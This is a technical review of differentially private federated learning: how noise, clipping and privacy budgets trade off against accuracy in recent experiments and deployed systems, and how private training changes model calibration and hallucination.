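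Nevertheless, the protection comes from the noise. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), researchers planted artificial secrets in the fine-tuning data of four language models and tried to make the models reproduce them. In one comparison, clipping alone cut the share they recovered from 46.9% to 5.1% for secrets that appeared five times, but only from 88.1% to 40.8% for secrets that appeared ten times. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, they recovered no complete secret from any of the models at any frequency, but the models lost more usefulness than with clipping alone.

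## How much accuracy does a given level of privacy cost?

The loss of accuracy is small when the privacy guarantee is weak and grows steeply as the guarantee gets stronger. *EFFEKT* (2026), which presents a method for transferring what clients learn to a large pretrained model, shows this usual pattern. In one test, clients learned to recognise cars from CompCars, a collection of car photographs. Training ran for 500 rounds, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each. Every client clipped its own update and added noise to it, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. For this method and an older one, FedPromo, the table gives the share of photographs for which the model's first choice was right.

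| ε | EFFEKT | FedPromo |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 43.0% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 39.6% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 31.0% |
| 2.5 | 27.5% | 24.7% |
| 1 | 15.1% | 14.2% |

EFFEKT lost 3.4 points of accuracy between no privacy and $\varepsilon = 50$, another 0.6 between 50 and 10, and 12.4 between 2.5 and 1. Most of the first loss probably came from clipping, since the extra noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ did so little further harm. EFFEKT's lead over FedPromo shrank from 7.2 points to 0.9, so using a better algorithm helped little once the noise was heavy.

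### What sets the cost

Most of the factors behind the accuracy loss fit in one formula, which needs a measure of privacy that combines simply over rounds. Gaussian differential privacy provides one, a single number $\mu$. Under this measure, finding out whether someone contributed is at least as hard as telling whether one random draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. One release with noise multiplier $\sigma$ has $\mu = 1/\sigma$, and $T$ such releases together have $\mu = \sqrt T/\sigma$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\mu$ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to $\varepsilon$ of about 2, 4.4 and 10.

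Suppose $N$ contributors all take part in $T$ rounds and a trusted server adds the noise. The noise multiplier must then be $\sqrt T/\mu$, and for a model with $d$ parameters the noise on the average update has a length of about

$$\frac{C\sqrt{dT}}{\mu N}$$

With a million parameters, 100 rounds, 10,000 clients, $C = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, the noise has length 1, which is also the maximum length of the average update. Halving $\mu$ doubles the noise, as does quadrupling the model size or the number of rounds. Ten times as many contributors cut the noise to a tenth, so adding contributors is the most effective way to reduce it.

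$N$ is the number of units the guarantee protects, such as clients or records. If the 10,000 clients hold 100 records each, $N$ is a million under a sample-level guarantee, and the noise length drops from 1 to 0.01. Adding the noise locally multiplies its length by $\sqrt N$, which for a client-level guarantee with 10,000 clients raises it from 1 to 100.

Small datasets therefore lose more accuracy for a given level of privacy. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) describes an experiment that split three tables of medical and banking data among 3, 5 or 10 clients, and reports higher final values of $\varepsilon$ on the smaller tables. A record in a small table makes up a larger share of the data and enters a batch of a given size more often.

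Random selection also favours sample-level privacy. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) gives both sample-level and client-level guarantees for one algorithm. The sample-level guarantee uses the probability that the server picks a client and the client then picks a given record. The client-level guarantee uses only the probability that the server picks the client. If a tenth of the clients take part and each uses 1% of its records per step, the probability is 0.1% for a record and 10% for a client.

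The formula leaves out the bias from clipping, which grows when contributions differ, so differences between clients' data can reduce accuracy further. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning*, trained a small image classifier to grade Alzheimer's disease from 5,120 brain scans divided among four simulated hospitals. They tried six ways of combining the updates, first with hospitals of equal size and then with hospitals holding between 512 and 2,048 scans. With plain federated averaging, server noise lowered accuracy by 4.8 points when the hospitals were equal in size and by 5.5 when they were not. With a rule that takes the median of the clients' values, the loss rose from 3.5 points to 8.8. With the other four rules, it hardly changed or fell slightly. The hospitals differed mainly in size and had a similar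 mix of diagnoses, so the experiment was only a mild test of how differences in data affect accuracy.

### What the error bounds say

Theorists ask how small the error of any private method can be. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, answered this for $m$ clients who hold $N$ records between them and do not trust the server. Each client adds its own noise, and the guarantee covers one record. The best achievable average squared error in the model's $d$ parameters is, up to logarithmic factors,

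$$\frac{d}{N} + \frac{m\,d^2}{N^2\mu^2}$$

The first term is the error from having limited data, which would remain without any privacy. The second is the error added by the privacy noise. Over $K$ rounds, a client with $n = N/m$ records adds noise of standard deviation $2B\sqrt K/(\mu n)$ to each coordinate of its average gradient, where $B$ is the clipping bound. Averaging over $m$ clients divides the variance by $m$, and summing over the $d$ coordinates multiplies it by $d$. If gradient coordinates stay about the same size as $d$ grows, $B^2$ must grow in proportion to $d$. Multiplying these factors and replacing $n$ by $N/m$ gives the second term, apart from the factor $K$, which needs to grow only like the logarithm of $N$.

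Doubling the model's size doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Doubling every client's data halves the first and quarters the second, so privacy accounts for a smaller share of the total as data grows. Halving $\mu$ quadruples the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Spreading the same records over twice as many clients doubles the accuracy lost to privacy, because more clients add noise and each has less data to offset it. A trusted server that added the noise once would remove the factor $m$.

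Dividing the second term by the first gives $d/(n\mu^2)$, so privacy accounts for most of the error once the number of parameters exceeds the records per client times $\mu^2$. With 100 parameters, 10,000 records per client and $\mu = 1$, privacy adds about 1% to the error. At $\mu = 0.1$, it doubles the error. With a million parameters, 1,000 records per client and $\mu = 1$, it multiplies the error by about 1,000.

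That last figure should not be taken literally, because the theorem does not cover neural networks. Auddy and colleagues assume that the loss changes smoothly and curves upward in every direction, so there is a single best model, and that all clients draw their records from the same distribution. They also measure error as a distance between parameters, but two neural networks with very different parameters can classify equally well. The bound explains why private training works well for small statistical models and poorly for large networks trained from scratch, but it cannot predict a network's accuracy.

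Accuracy at a given level of privacy also depends on the algorithm. In simulations, the error fell and then rose as the number of iterations increased, because each extra iteration meant adding more noise to every iteration. Federated averaging with a single round saves communication, but it is biased when many clients each hold little data, because averaging many poorly fitted models does not cancel their shared errors. With a million records in total, this bias becomes serious well above 1,000 clients. In one remedy from Auddy and colleagues, each client makes a single corrective step after the first average. This method needs two rounds and stays near the optimum while the number of clients is well below about 10,000.

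### What recent federated experiments report

The best recent result at a small $\varepsilon$ comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G*, they simulated 16 clients with four types of robot arm, which learned to pick up, pack and stack objects and to open drawers. Each client held 500 recorded demonstrations. The model has one part that processes images, one that processes instructions and one that produces movements. At the other extreme, Leope, Eloff and Dlamini (2025), in *Privacy vs. Utility in Federated Learning*, compared noise distributions on 1,000 synthetic patient records divided among six clients. The table compares both with the car and brain-scan experiments.

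| Experiment | Data | Model | Privacy unit | ε | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated robot tasks, 16 clients | Vision-language-action model, 8.5 million trainable parameters | One demonstration | 0.5 | 84.8% of tasks | 72.7% with a tuned split of the budget, 35.6% with a uniform split |
| *EFFEKT* | Car photographs | Pretrained model that learns from clients | One client | 10 | 43.0% | 39.0% |
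| *EFFEKT* | Car photographs | The same | One client | 1 | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues | Brain scans, 4 clients | Small convolutional network | One client | None given | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| Leope and colleagues | Synthetic patient records, 6 clients | Two-layer network | One record's inputs | 4 | Squared error 0.321 | Squared error 0.331 |

In the robot experiment, how the privacy budget was divided mattered more than having one. Liu and colleagues first added noise to one part of the model at a time, at a noise multiplier of 4. This lowered task success by 1.1 points for the instruction part, 9.6 for the image part and 16.0 for the movement part. A small error in movement makes the gripper miss, but slightly misreading an instruction usually changes nothing. They then used an optimiser to split one total budget among the three parts, weighing how sensitive each part's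 data was against how well the part tolerated noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it gave 61% of the budget to movement, 31% to images and 8% to instructions.

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this split kept 72.7% task success, 12 points below training without privacy. A split by sensitivity alone reached 58.1%, and a uniform split reached 35.6%. The movement part also sent updates every round, the image part every fifth round, and the instruction part every tenth, so the less urgent parts used the privacy budget less often. The privacy guarantee covers one demonstration, and all the robots were simulated. A team that measures noise tolerance on its own private data would also have to count that measurement against the budget.

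The brain-scan experiment shows how hard client-level privacy is to achieve with few clients. Its noise multiplier was only 0.01, which for plain averaging gives $\mu = 100$ in a single round. Over the 20 rounds, the formal $\varepsilon$ comes to roughly 100,000, which provides no practical protection, yet accuracy still fell by about five points. A guarantee of $\mu = 1$ over all 20 rounds would have required a noise multiplier of 4.5, 450 times as large.

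Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues deliberately report no $\varepsilon$. They judged privacy by simulating an attack in which one hospital tries to learn whether another took part. They also tested a variant that adjusts the noise in each round according to how far apart the clients' models are. With equal hospitals, it recovered about half the loss under federated averaging, reaching 90.5%. They present the variant as a rule of thumb without a formal guarantee.

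Leope and colleagues' results cannot be used to rank the noise distributions, although they recommend Gaussian noise. The squared error was 0.321 both without noise and with Laplace noise, 0.323 with exponential and uniform noise, 0.325 with Gaussian noise and 0.328 with Poisson noise. The labels were random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the inputs, which were a patient's age and bill. Always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.083, and always answering 1 about 0.333, so even the noise-free model had learned nothing useful.

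Leope and colleagues also added the noise to the input data rather than the updates, and they acknowledge that most of their runs carry no formal guarantee. When they repeated a run with a formal guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4$ under five random seeds, the standard deviation of the error was 0.016, more than twice the gap between the best and worst distributions.

*Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) reports a clearer order, with Laplace noise first, Gaussian noise second and an adaptive form of Gaussian noise last. It compares budgets from $\varepsilon = 100$ to 200, at which the definition of differential privacy allows a probability to grow by a factor of more than $10^{43}$. In theory, Gaussian noise is better for large models at useful budgets. Engineers scale Laplace noise to the sum of the absolute changes that one contributor can cause, and Gaussian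 noise to the length of the change. For an update with 10,000 coordinates, the sum can be 100 times the length. With Leope and colleagues' two inputs, the ratio is at most 1.4, so their setting could show little difference between the two kinds of noise.

### Why the figures do not compare

A smaller $\varepsilon$ can give a client weaker protection if it covers less of the client's data. In the robot experiment, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ covers one demonstration. A client contributed 500 demonstrations, so the simple rule for groups gives $\varepsilon = 250$ for the whole client. In the car experiment, $\varepsilon = 10$ covers everything a client sent, so it better protects someone who wants to hide their participation altogether.

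The privacy guarantee also depends on who is trying to learn about a client. The privacy calculation for the car experiment includes the protection from choosing clients at random in each round, but this protects a client only from those who don't know which clients took part. A server that picked the clients does know, so the guarantee against it is weaker than the one in the table, even though the clients added the noise themselves.

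Two other conventions can change the reported $\varepsilon$ without changing the algorithm. The first is the definition of neighbouring datasets. Auddy and colleagues replace one record with another, which can shift a sum by up to $2C$, while the usual definition for DP-SGD adds or removes a record, which shifts it by at most $C$. The same noise therefore gives a $\mu$ twice as large under replacement. The second is the accounting method, which can give a loose bound on $\varepsilon$.

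*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) covers more than 70 recent studies of private federated learning. Across them, $\varepsilon$ ranges from 0.01 to 1,000, $\delta$ from 0 to 0.5, and the number of clients from 2 to 25 million. Some privacy guarantees cover a record, some a client, and some only the labels. Most of the models are small networks or linear classifiers.

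A rule of thumb for $\varepsilon$ is therefore useful only once the unit is fixed. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a study of predicting high blood pressure, cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that treats $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less as strong privacy. In that study, as in others, accuracy fell as $\varepsilon$ shrank.

Accuracy losses are also hard to compare. A drop from 43% to 39% in classifying many kinds of car and a drop from 93% to 88% in classifying four stages of a disease are both four or five points, but they remove different shares of what the model had learned. A fair comparison changes only the method and keeps the data, model, privacy unit, trust assumptions and privacy accounting the same. The two columns for EFFEKT and FedPromo meet that standard, as do the three ways of splitting the robot's privacy budget.

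### Ways to buy accuracy at the same guarantee

**Larger cohorts.** A cohort is the group of clients in one round. A larger one spreads the same noise over more updates, but it also makes each client take part more often, which costs privacy and calls for a larger noise multiplier. A standard approximation for random cohorts that contain a share $q$ of all clients shows the balance:

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)}$$

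The table applies it to a million clients, 10,000 rounds, $C = 1$ and $\mu = 1$.

| Clients per round | Noise multiplier needed | Noise per parameter on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.00047 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.00012 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.00010 |

Increasing the cohort from 1,000 to 10,000 clients cuts the noise about fourfold. The true gain is larger, because the approximation understates the privacy loss when the noise multiplier is small. Cohorts larger than 10,000 reduce the noise very little, because it is already near a floor of $C\sqrt T/(\mu N)$, which depends on the total population $N$ and not on the cohort size. Reducing the noise further requires a larger population or fewer rounds.

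**Public pretraining.** A model that has already learned general skills from public data can need fewer rounds of private training, and most of its weights can stay fixed. The robots' model has about 7.45 billion weights, but Liu and colleagues trained only 8.5 million, mostly in small matrices added alongside the frozen ones. Noise length grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so at the same clipping bound the noise is about 30 times shorter than if they had trained every weight. They did not train the whole model privately for comparison, so the gain in accuracy is harder to estimate. The privacy guarantee covers only the private stage, so it does not protect any personal details in the "public" data.

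**Noise that cancels across rounds.** A model's weights after many rounds are the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps, so what matters most is the noise in that sum. Independent noise builds up in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The server can do better by remembering its earlier draws and subtracting part of them later. One such recipe uses a fresh draw $z_t$ in each round and adds

$$z_t - \tfrac12 z_{t-1} - \tfrac18 z_{t-2} - \tfrac1{16} z_{t-3} - \dots$$

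Suppose the first three draws are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2. The server adds 0.8 in round one. In round two it adds −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8, which brings the running total to 0. In round three it adds 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the total is 0.3. With independent noise, the totals would have been 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6.

An observer who sees every round can also combine them to remove some of the noise, so each draw must be larger to give the same guarantee, about 1.8 times as large for 1,000 rounds. The accumulated noise then has a standard deviation about 3.3 times that of one independent draw, compared with 31.6 times for independent noise. Over 100 rounds, the multiples are 2.5 and 10. This comparison assumes that each client takes part only once and that the independent noise gets no benefit from random sampling. If clients return, their contributions overlap and the draws must be larger still, so it helps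 to keep a client's rounds far apart.

**Adaptive clipping.** Updates usually shrink during training. If the clipping bound stays at 1 while typical updates have shrunk to 0.2, the noise is five times as large as it needs to be. Adaptive clipping moves the bound to follow a chosen quantile of the update lengths, such as the median. In each round, clients report whether their update was shorter than the bound, and the server adds a little noise to the count of shorter updates. If 80% were shorter and the target is 50%, the server lowers the bound, for example by multiplying it by $e^{-0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.94$. The count is a single number, so protecting it uses little of the privacy budget.

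Liu and colleagues adjusted a separate clipping bound for each part of their model in this way, but none of their tests measures how much this helped on its own. Rehn and colleagues found that stronger privacy can call for a larger bound, so the median is not always the right target and may clip too tightly.

**Tighter accounting.** Better mathematics can lower the reported $\varepsilon$ of a run that has already finished. Take 100 rounds with a noise multiplier of 10 and every client present. The exact answer is $\mu = 1$, or $\varepsilon \approx 4.4$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A popular shortcut tracks another measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). One release costs $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, the costs of successive rounds add up, and the total converts to

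$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

For this run $\rho = 0.5$, so the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 5.3$. An engineer who used the formula to keep $\varepsilon$ within 4.4 would add about 19% more noise than necessary.

The gap widens when the algorithm is more complex. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies clients who pass the model among themselves without a server. Each client sees only the messages that reach it, and a model that has passed through several clients reveals less about the first. Li and colleagues tracked the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses, which earlier analyses had summarised in a few numbers. They consistently obtained smaller values of $\varepsilon$, which let them add less noise and train more accurate models.

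**Distributed noise.** Clients can each add only part of the noise and use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates, which avoids the extra factor of $\sqrt N$ in total noise that comes with local noise. In one such method, clients add Laplace noise to their gradients and split the noisy gradients into random shares for several intermediate servers, so that the main server can reconstruct only the sum. Wei and colleagues, who proposed this method, report substantially higher accuracy than with local noise alone.

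Li and colleagues analysed a version without a server. Two neighbouring clients agree on a secret random vector, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. The vector hides both updates from anyone without the secret and cancels out in the average, so only a smaller independent noise remains. The protection weakens if a neighbour reveals the secret.

### What deployed systems use

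Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, combines several of these methods. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes two generations of the system. In the older one, phones computed updates and the server combined them using DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds noise correlated across rounds. Random sampling was impractical because the set of available phones changes with the time of day. Engineers instead let each phone contribute at most once in a set period, such as 144 hours. They later used the timestamps to work out how many rounds had separated a phone's contributions and how often one phone could have taken part, which determined the privacy loss.

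In the newer system, phones upload encrypted training data once. Only programs that Google has published in a public log can decrypt it, and they run inside trusted execution environments. The older rule was that raw data never leaves the phone, whereas protection now depends on the hardware and the published code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution hardware has known security limitations.

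In return, the server has the whole pool of uploads before training starts and can schedule their use. If a million phones have uploaded and each round uses 10,000, no phone's data needs to be reused for 100 rounds. The server gives every phone the same number of turns, spaces them as widely as possible and then chooses the noise correlation to suit that schedule.

Daly and colleagues report that Gboard models train faster and reach better accuracy under smaller privacy budgets with the new system than with the old one. They attribute this to a training schedule that no longer depends on which phones are available. The new system also reaches more phones.

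Google's engineers calculated the old system's budgets in zCDP, and the $\varepsilon$ that corresponds to a given zCDP value depends on $\delta$. For example, if a model's zCDP fell from 0.6 to 0.2, $\varepsilon$ would fall from about 8.0 to 4.5 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, a reasonable choice for a very large population. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ would fall from about 5.9 to 3.2. If nothing else changed, cutting zCDP to a third would require noise about 1.7 times as large.

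Restarting a long training run after a failure can weaken privacy. If a server repeated a round with fresh noise and released both results, an observer could average them to remove part of the noise. The new system prevents this by never restarting from a point before the last released model. For example, if a run publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, training can resume only from round 200 or later.

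Organisations with few participants have no comparable record. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews federated training at US national laboratories, including a system that lets three nuclear weapons laboratories train language models together. The laboratories share only model weights and manage the remaining risk with access controls and reviews before release. With three participants, the formula for the noise makes a client-level guarantee hard to achieve. Kotevska and colleagues write that differential privacy can materially reduce a model's usefulness, and that researchers have so far shown better trade-offs in controlled settings but not in the largest deployed systems.

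## Does private training make a model more or less sure of itself?

Private training usually makes a classifier overconfident. The main cause appears to be clipping, which limits the influence of examples that would otherwise lower the model's confidence. Noise raises confidence in some models and lowers it in others, but on average it lowers the probability of the more likely answer. Which effect is stronger depends on the clipping bound, the amount of noise and the task. In one recent experiment, private training made language models less confident. Accuracy doesn't measure these changes, because two models can make the same mistakes with very different confidence.

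### How clipping makes a model overconfident

Take an illustration with the simplest possible data. Every input is identical, 80% of the records carry label 1 and 20% carry label 0, as if 100 patients had the same symptoms and 80 of them had the disease. The best answer for any of them is an 80% chance of label 1. A logistic model computes a raw score $z$, called the logit, and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For one record with label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is $p - y$. A record with label 1 therefore pushes the logit up with strength $1-p$, and a record with label 0 pushes it down with strength $p$. Training settles where the pushes balance:

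$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.80$$

Now clip each record's gradient at 0.1. At $p = 0.80$, the push from a label-1 record shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, which is half its strength. The push from a label-0 record shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, an eighth of its strength. The upward total is now 0.08 and the downward total 0.02, so the logit rises. Once $p$ passes 0.9, the label-1 records push with less than 0.1 and clipping no longer touches them, while the label-0 records stay at the limit. The new balance is

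$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.975$$

The model still predicts label 1 for every input and is still right 80% of the time, but its confidence in that label has risen from 80% to 97.5%. Clipping has reduced the influence of the minority records, which were the only ones keeping its confidence down, and a tighter clipping bound reduces their influence further.

| Clipping bound on the logit gradient | Confidence in label 1 | Accuracy | ECE |
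|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 80% | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 80% | 0.175 |
| 0.01 | 0.9975 | 80% | 0.1975 |

DP-SGD clips the gradient over all the weights, and the length of that gradient is $|p-y|$ times a factor that depends on the input. The bounds in the table are therefore not comparable with the bounds that engineers choose. In both cases, though, records that contradict the model have long gradients, and clipping shortens those most.

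Overconfidence of this type raises the loss without lowering accuracy. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the true label, so a confident error adds a lot to the loss. In the illustration, a label-0 record has a loss of 1.6 when the model gives its label 20% and 3.7 when the model gives it 2.5%. The average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.76. Bu and colleagues saw a similar split when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At $\varepsilon = 1.25$, accuracy improved during training but the loss did not fall. For the last 2,500 of about 54,000 steps, they switched to global clipping, which shrinks every gradient by the same factor. The test loss fell from 1.79 to 1.08, although accuracy ended at 73.1%, compared with 74.1% in the run without the switch.

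The illustration also shows why scaling every push by a common factor would help. If clipping halved every push, both sides of the balance would halve and $p$ would stay at 0.80.

### How noise moves confidence

The second illustration uses the unclipped model with $p = 0.80$, whose logit is about 1.39. Suppose the noise in the weights shifts this logit by a random amount with standard deviation 1. A shift of one standard deviation down gives a logit of 0.39 and a confidence of about 0.60, while the same shift up gives a logit of 2.39 and a confidence of about 0.92. The downward shift lowers confidence by 0.20 and the upward shift raises it by only 0.12, because the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens near 1. Over many such models, the average probability of label 1 is therefore about 0.76.

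About 8% of the noisy models have a negative logit. They predict label 0 and are right only 20% of the time, so average accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Average top-label confidence falls less, to about 0.78, because these models still assign label 0 a probability above 50%. Noise of this size leaves the models only slightly overconfident on average, but a single model may be underconfident by 20 points or overconfident by 12.

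Clipping makes this worse by weakening the correction. Suppose noise has pushed the logit far too high, so that $p$ is close to 1. Without clipping, the label-0 records pull the model back with a total strength of nearly 0.2. Clipping at 0.1 reduces that to at most 0.02, so the model stays overconfident for longer. Watson and colleagues found the same interference in the loss.

Bu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect noise alone to do little harm to calibration. If clipping shrinks every gradient equally, each private training step is an ordinary step plus independent noise. This closely resembles stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method for sampling models that are plausible given the data. Averaging the predictions of many such models gives well-calibrated probabilities, but a private run normally releases only one model, so it gets only part of this benefit.

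### What the measurements found

The main study of these effects in real classifiers is *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022). They wanted models close to the best that private training could achieve, so they started from networks pretrained on public data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for four text tasks. For three image tasks, they trained only a final layer on top of a fixed image network. They trained each classifier on centralized data, with and without sample-level privacy, and measured accuracy and ECE on test data. The table gives their results at $\varepsilon = 8$.

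| Task | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | ECE without privacy | ECE with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| SUN397 (types of scene) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 0.106 | 0.130 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 |
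| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 |

Private training raised the ECE on all seven tasks. It more than quadrupled on Food101 and more than quintupled on QNLI, but rose by only 0.011 on CIFAR-10. The loss in accuracy was a poor predictor of the rise in ECE. CIFAR-10 and MNLI both lost about 3.5 points of accuracy, but the ECE rose nine times as much on MNLI as on CIFAR-10.

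In the examples Zhang and colleagues plotted, the private models were overconfident, as expected from the clipping illustration. They gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to 100%, whether it was right or wrong.

A tighter privacy budget can worsen calibration much more than accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the image tasks at $\varepsilon = 3$, accuracy on SUN397 fell by only one more point, to 67.5%, but the ECE more than doubled, from 0.130 to 0.281. On Food101, accuracy fell to 71.0% and the ECE rose to 0.246. On CIFAR-10, both numbers barely changed.

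Earlier measurements by Bu and colleagues show a change in the same direction. With per-example clipping, private training raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.025 on MNIST, from 0.139 to 0.200 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.130 to 0.220 on the sentence-pair task. Their CIFAR-10 model, a small network trained from scratch at $\varepsilon = 1.96$, had 47.6% accuracy and an average confidence of 75.3%. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so those two figures imply an ECE of at least 0.277 and cannot describe the same predictions as the 0.200. Both results still indicate strong overconfidence.

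On MNIST, the private model was overconfident in some confidence ranges and underconfident in others, where it was highly accurate but not very sure. ECE does not show this, because it averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction.

*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) partially replicates Zhang and colleagues' study. It is mainly about adjusting the clipping bound during training, but it also tests calibration on MNIST, with five random seeds per setting. For plain DP-SGD, the ECE rose from 0.023 at $\varepsilon = 8$ to 0.027 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 0.034 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5% and 94.0%. The ECE also rose as $\varepsilon$ fell for all seven other private methods tested. The value at $\varepsilon = 2$ is close to the 0.025 that Bu and colleagues measured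 on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 2.32$. MNIST is an easy task, though, and the ECE does not show whether the models were too sure or not sure enough.

### Is clipping really the cause?

Private training adds clipping and noise, and it usually produces a less accurate model, which might be badly calibrated for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes of poor calibration.

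They first raised the clipping bound while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed. On artificial data with two overlapping groups of points, raising the bound from 0.1 to 1 and then 10 improved calibration substantially and barely changed accuracy. With RoBERTa on MNLI, a larger bound lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly. The noise grows with the bound, so the better-calibrated models were trained with more noise, which is evidence against noise being the cause of the miscalibration. When they removed clipping and kept only the noise, the ECE fell sharply and accuracy rose.

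To test whether private models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) only because they were less accurate, researchers stopped training ordinary models early, which brought their accuracy within one point of the private models'. The gap in ECE remained. In a related test on MNLI, an ordinary model trained for only two epochs reached 84.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.029, while the private model reached 82.8% with an ECE of 0.166. Other ways of limiting a model, such as randomly switching off some units during training, also tended to lower accuracy without producing the private model's large ECE.

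One of their non-private runs was an exception, with worse calibration than the private model. After eight epochs with default settings, it reached 86.8% accuracy but had an ECE of 0.187, compared with 0.036 after six epochs. Overtraining can therefore cause as much overconfidence as privacy does, so the size of the privacy effect depends on which non-private model is used for comparison.

However, the two kinds of overconfidence have different causes. An overtrained model has usually memorised its training examples, so its confidence is justified on them but not on new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their private QNLI model had a similarly high ECE on training and new examples. We would expect this if clipping moves the point at which training settles, as in the illustration, where the model is miscalibrated even on its training data.

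In another test, close to the illustration, Zhang and colleagues replaced 60% or 80% of the training labels in MNLI, which has three possible labels, with labels drawn at random. Some random draws matched the right label, so about 60% or 47% of the labels stayed correct, respectively, and any higher confidence was unjustified. The private models were still nearly 100% confident.

The evidence from global clipping is less consistent. If unequal clipping causes most of the overconfidence, shrinking all gradients by the same factor should remove most of it without changing the noise or the privacy guarantee. In Bu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, this cut the ECE from 0.200 to 0.033 but lowered accuracy by four points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the ECE only from 0.090 to 0.080 on CIFAR-10 and made almost no difference on MNLI (0.167 against 0.166). Unequal clipping is therefore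 probably not the only cause of overconfidence in large pretrained models, though clipping in some form clearly matters. Whatever the cause, a separate correction after training removes much of the calibration error.

### Language models that become less sure

The newest evidence on language models suggests the opposite. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a text generator with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They included articles on science and AI that were newer than the model's original training data to see what it learned from fine-tuning alone.

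A text generator gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Ramesh and colleagues measured how widely it spreads that probability using the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of it and the effective vocabulary size, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an effective vocabulary of 2, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has one of about 1.4. Both measures were higher after private training, and higher at $\varepsilon = 8$ than at $\varepsilon = 16$, so the private models were less sure of the next token.

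The privately trained models were also wrong more often. The researchers had each model write articles from a title and checked what share of the statements the real article supported. On AI topics, the share was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so private training at $\varepsilon = 8$ gave no measurable improvement. Human annotators also found more unsupported statements in articles from the $\varepsilon = 16$ model than in those from the model trained without privacy.

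Ramesh and colleagues used a much simpler model to show how noise can flatten predictions. It counts how often each word follows another in invented facts of the form person, food, place, and turns the counts into probabilities. They added random noise to every count, including those of pairs that never occur, and set negative results to zero. Suppose a word appears four times in the data, always followed by "Paris", and 24 other words could follow it but never do. Laplace noise of scale 3 leaves each unseen word with an average count of 1.5, or 36 together, so the probability of "Paris" drops from 100% to roughly 10%. The model produced more false statements as they increased the noise, and slightly fewer when they deliberately made it overconfident in facts it had seen. It uses no gradients and none of the clipping in DP-SGD, so it isolates the effect of noise.

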